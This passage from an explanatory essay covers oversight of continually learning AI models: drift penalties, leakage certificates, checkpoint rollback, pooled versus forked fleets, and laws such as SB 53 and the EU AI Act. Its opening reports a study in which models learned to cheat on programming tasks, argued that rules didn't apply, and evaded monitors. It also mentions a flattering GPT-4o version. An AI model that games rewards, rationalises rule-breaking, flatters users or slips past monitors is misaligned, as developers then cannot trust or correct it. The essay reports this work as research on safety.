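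In the other test, the models worked on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. Character-trained models still learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. Monitors also caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. On the harmful requests, the reasoning behind 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Character training may therefore have taught the models to find excuses for breaking the rules.

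After learning to cheat at programming, the character-trained models still cheated less on written tasks of a different kind. The experiment was harsher than most live training would be, since it rewarded forbidden behaviour directly. Daily character training might withstand occasional bad lessons from customers, but it looks much less likely to withstand a flaw in the reward itself, which the developer would have to find and fix.

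### Limits on change

Another proposal is to keep the model close to the version that passed its tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation if the model moved too far. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a similar idea as a penalty during training. Leaving out an optional term for stored examples, the loss is

L = L_new + λR

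L_new measures how well the model meets current preferences, R measures how far it has departed from earlier approved versions, and λ sets the weight given to that departure. A large λ preserves old mistakes along with good behaviour, while a small one lets the model drift.

The distance between two versions' weights is easy to compute, but it can be a misleading measure of how much the model's behavior has changed. A limit on that distance treats equal changes to two weights alike, even if one affects the output far more. For example, if a model's output is 10a + 0.1b, where a and b are weights, raising a by 0.1 changes the output by 1, while raising b by 0.1 changes it by only 0.01.

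In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) measure changes in behaviour instead. The developer declares in advance which inputs an update is meant to affect, such as medical questions, and then measures how often decisions change elsewhere, which the paper calls leakage. In their tests with adapters, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9% of the model's answers on other subjects, but an ordinary accuracy test would have shown only that accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points.

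Across 256 trained variants, leakage closely followed how far the new model's probabilities differed from the old one's on inputs outside the declared area, measured by KL divergence. Training the new model to match the old one's decisions on unlabelled questions worked much better than penalizing weight distance or mixing the new weights with the old, neither of which solved the problem. Usama and Qadir could then certify leakage below 5% using a few hundred to a few thousand questions, though one of two models lost part of a small gain in medicine.

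This method would be hard to apply to a pool. The leakage allowed by each update's certificate adds up, so twenty rounds at 5% each, or about four days at Cursor's pace, could in principle change every decision. To keep a year's total under 5%, each round could leak only about 0.003%. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 105,000 questions with no changed answers for each round. Comparing every version directly with the tested checkpoint avoids this accumulation. But when a fleet does thousands of kinds of work, it is hard to specify in advance which inputs the next round should affect.

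The certificates also cover only clear-cut decisions, such as multiple-choice answers. No update passed in open conversation, where changing how the computer grouped requests altered the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses.

### Going back

When a bad update gets through, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another post in the sequence by Subramani and colleagues, names human-readable memory and human control over updates, including the ability to roll them back, as the two properties that matter most for safety.

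Saved checkpoints also help the developer find the round that caused a fault. If the fault persists once it appears, the developer can test the middle checkpoint, discard half the range and repeat, which narrows 1,750 rounds to one in about 11 tests. For a model with 1.04 trillion weights, a year of checkpoints would take about 3,600 terabytes of storage, which a large company could afford.

Going back to earlier weights, though, erases every good lesson the fleet has learned since the bad round. The developer can train on the later records again, but copies with the fault produced them, so the fault may return. Restoring the weights also doesn't reverse payments the copies made or delete notes they left in shared files. And someone has to notice the problem first, which can take days, as it did with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o.

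### One model or many

Chan asks three questions about a world of continual learners: how many models there will be, how often they will update, and how large the updates will be. The answers to the first two give very different amounts of testing:

| Arrangement | Models | Updates | New versions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled fleet | 1 | Every five hours | About 5 |
| A model for each Fortune 500 company | 500 | Every minute | 720,000 |
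| An assistant for half the world's adults | About 3 billion | Daily (an assumption, since Chan gives no rate) | About 3 billion |

Pacchiardi and colleagues say that testing every step is infeasible when a system adapts often and separately to each user. This applies much more to the last two rows than to the first. The amount of testing needed also depends on the size of the updates. A fork that learns only where one importer books freight may need little testing, while a pooled round can change how the model handles every kind of work.

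A single shared model can be tested and corrected in one place, but a mistake in it reaches every firm. Suppose there are 10,000 firms, and each update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious fault that the checks miss. If each firm has its own separately updated fork, about ten firms get a bad update each round. If all the firms share one pooled model, usually none of them get a bad update, but in about one round in a thousand all 10,000 do. The average is ten affected firms per round in both cases.

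The chance of a fault may differ, however. If the developer can run 100,000 test questions per round, a pooled model gets all of them, while each of 10,000 separate forks gets ten. Pooling should therefore make failures rarer, but each one is larger and harder to clean up. The developer can limit the damage by sending a new version to 1% of the copies first. That would catch faults that users notice within an hour, as they do with most of Composer's edits, but not a habit that takes months to do harm.

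Companies might also separate the models that learn from the ones they sell. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that they will keep the most freely changing agents mostly inside the company and release snapshots as fast as they can test them. Customers would then get models that had passed full tests, but the pool would learn more slowly from customers' use. Employees and trusted partners would still use the untested versions.

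### Inspections and the law

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that rules based on a check between training and deployment will soon make little sense. If governments want to evaluate developers, he would prefer monthly or quarterly risk inspections. He also sees the uncertainty as a reason not to commit to a regulatory system now.

An inspector who tested only the current weights would see about one version in 146 with monthly visits, or one in 440 with quarterly visits. Inspecting the developer's records could cover the whole period, if the developer had logged what went into each round and how it tested the result. This should expose careless monitoring, but it would not stop a sudden bad update from doing damage between visits.

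California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A developer could therefore judge each five-hour round to be minor and never publish a new report, unless its framework required it to measure the total change since the last reported version.

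Other parts of the law fit a pool better. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model could come under it just by continuing to learn. Large developers must also report to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In most cases, they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A pool could go through 72 rounds in that time, so the developer would need to have kept the weights involved.

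New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version follows California's law closely, so it is likely to raise the same question about gradual change. It allows only 72 hours to report incidents.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that creates it and includes anything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. A pooled model would therefore legally remain the same model however much it changed, and its provider's duties would continue. For models that pose systemic risk, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to update their risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

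A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This could matter to a company that builds on someone else's model, as Cursor did. If each round used 0.05% of the original compute, the total would pass a third after 667 rounds, or about 139 days. No single round would come near that threshold, so whether the company becomes a provider depends on whether regulators add the rounds together.

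As Usama and Qadir point out, the EU's AI Act doesn't require high-risk systems that keep learning, such as some medical devices, to have a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in the first one. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices plan changes in a similar way. Extending this approach to pooled language models would require evidence that each round of learning had changed only what the developer declared. Usama and Qadir could provide such evidence for multiple-choice answers but not for open conversation.
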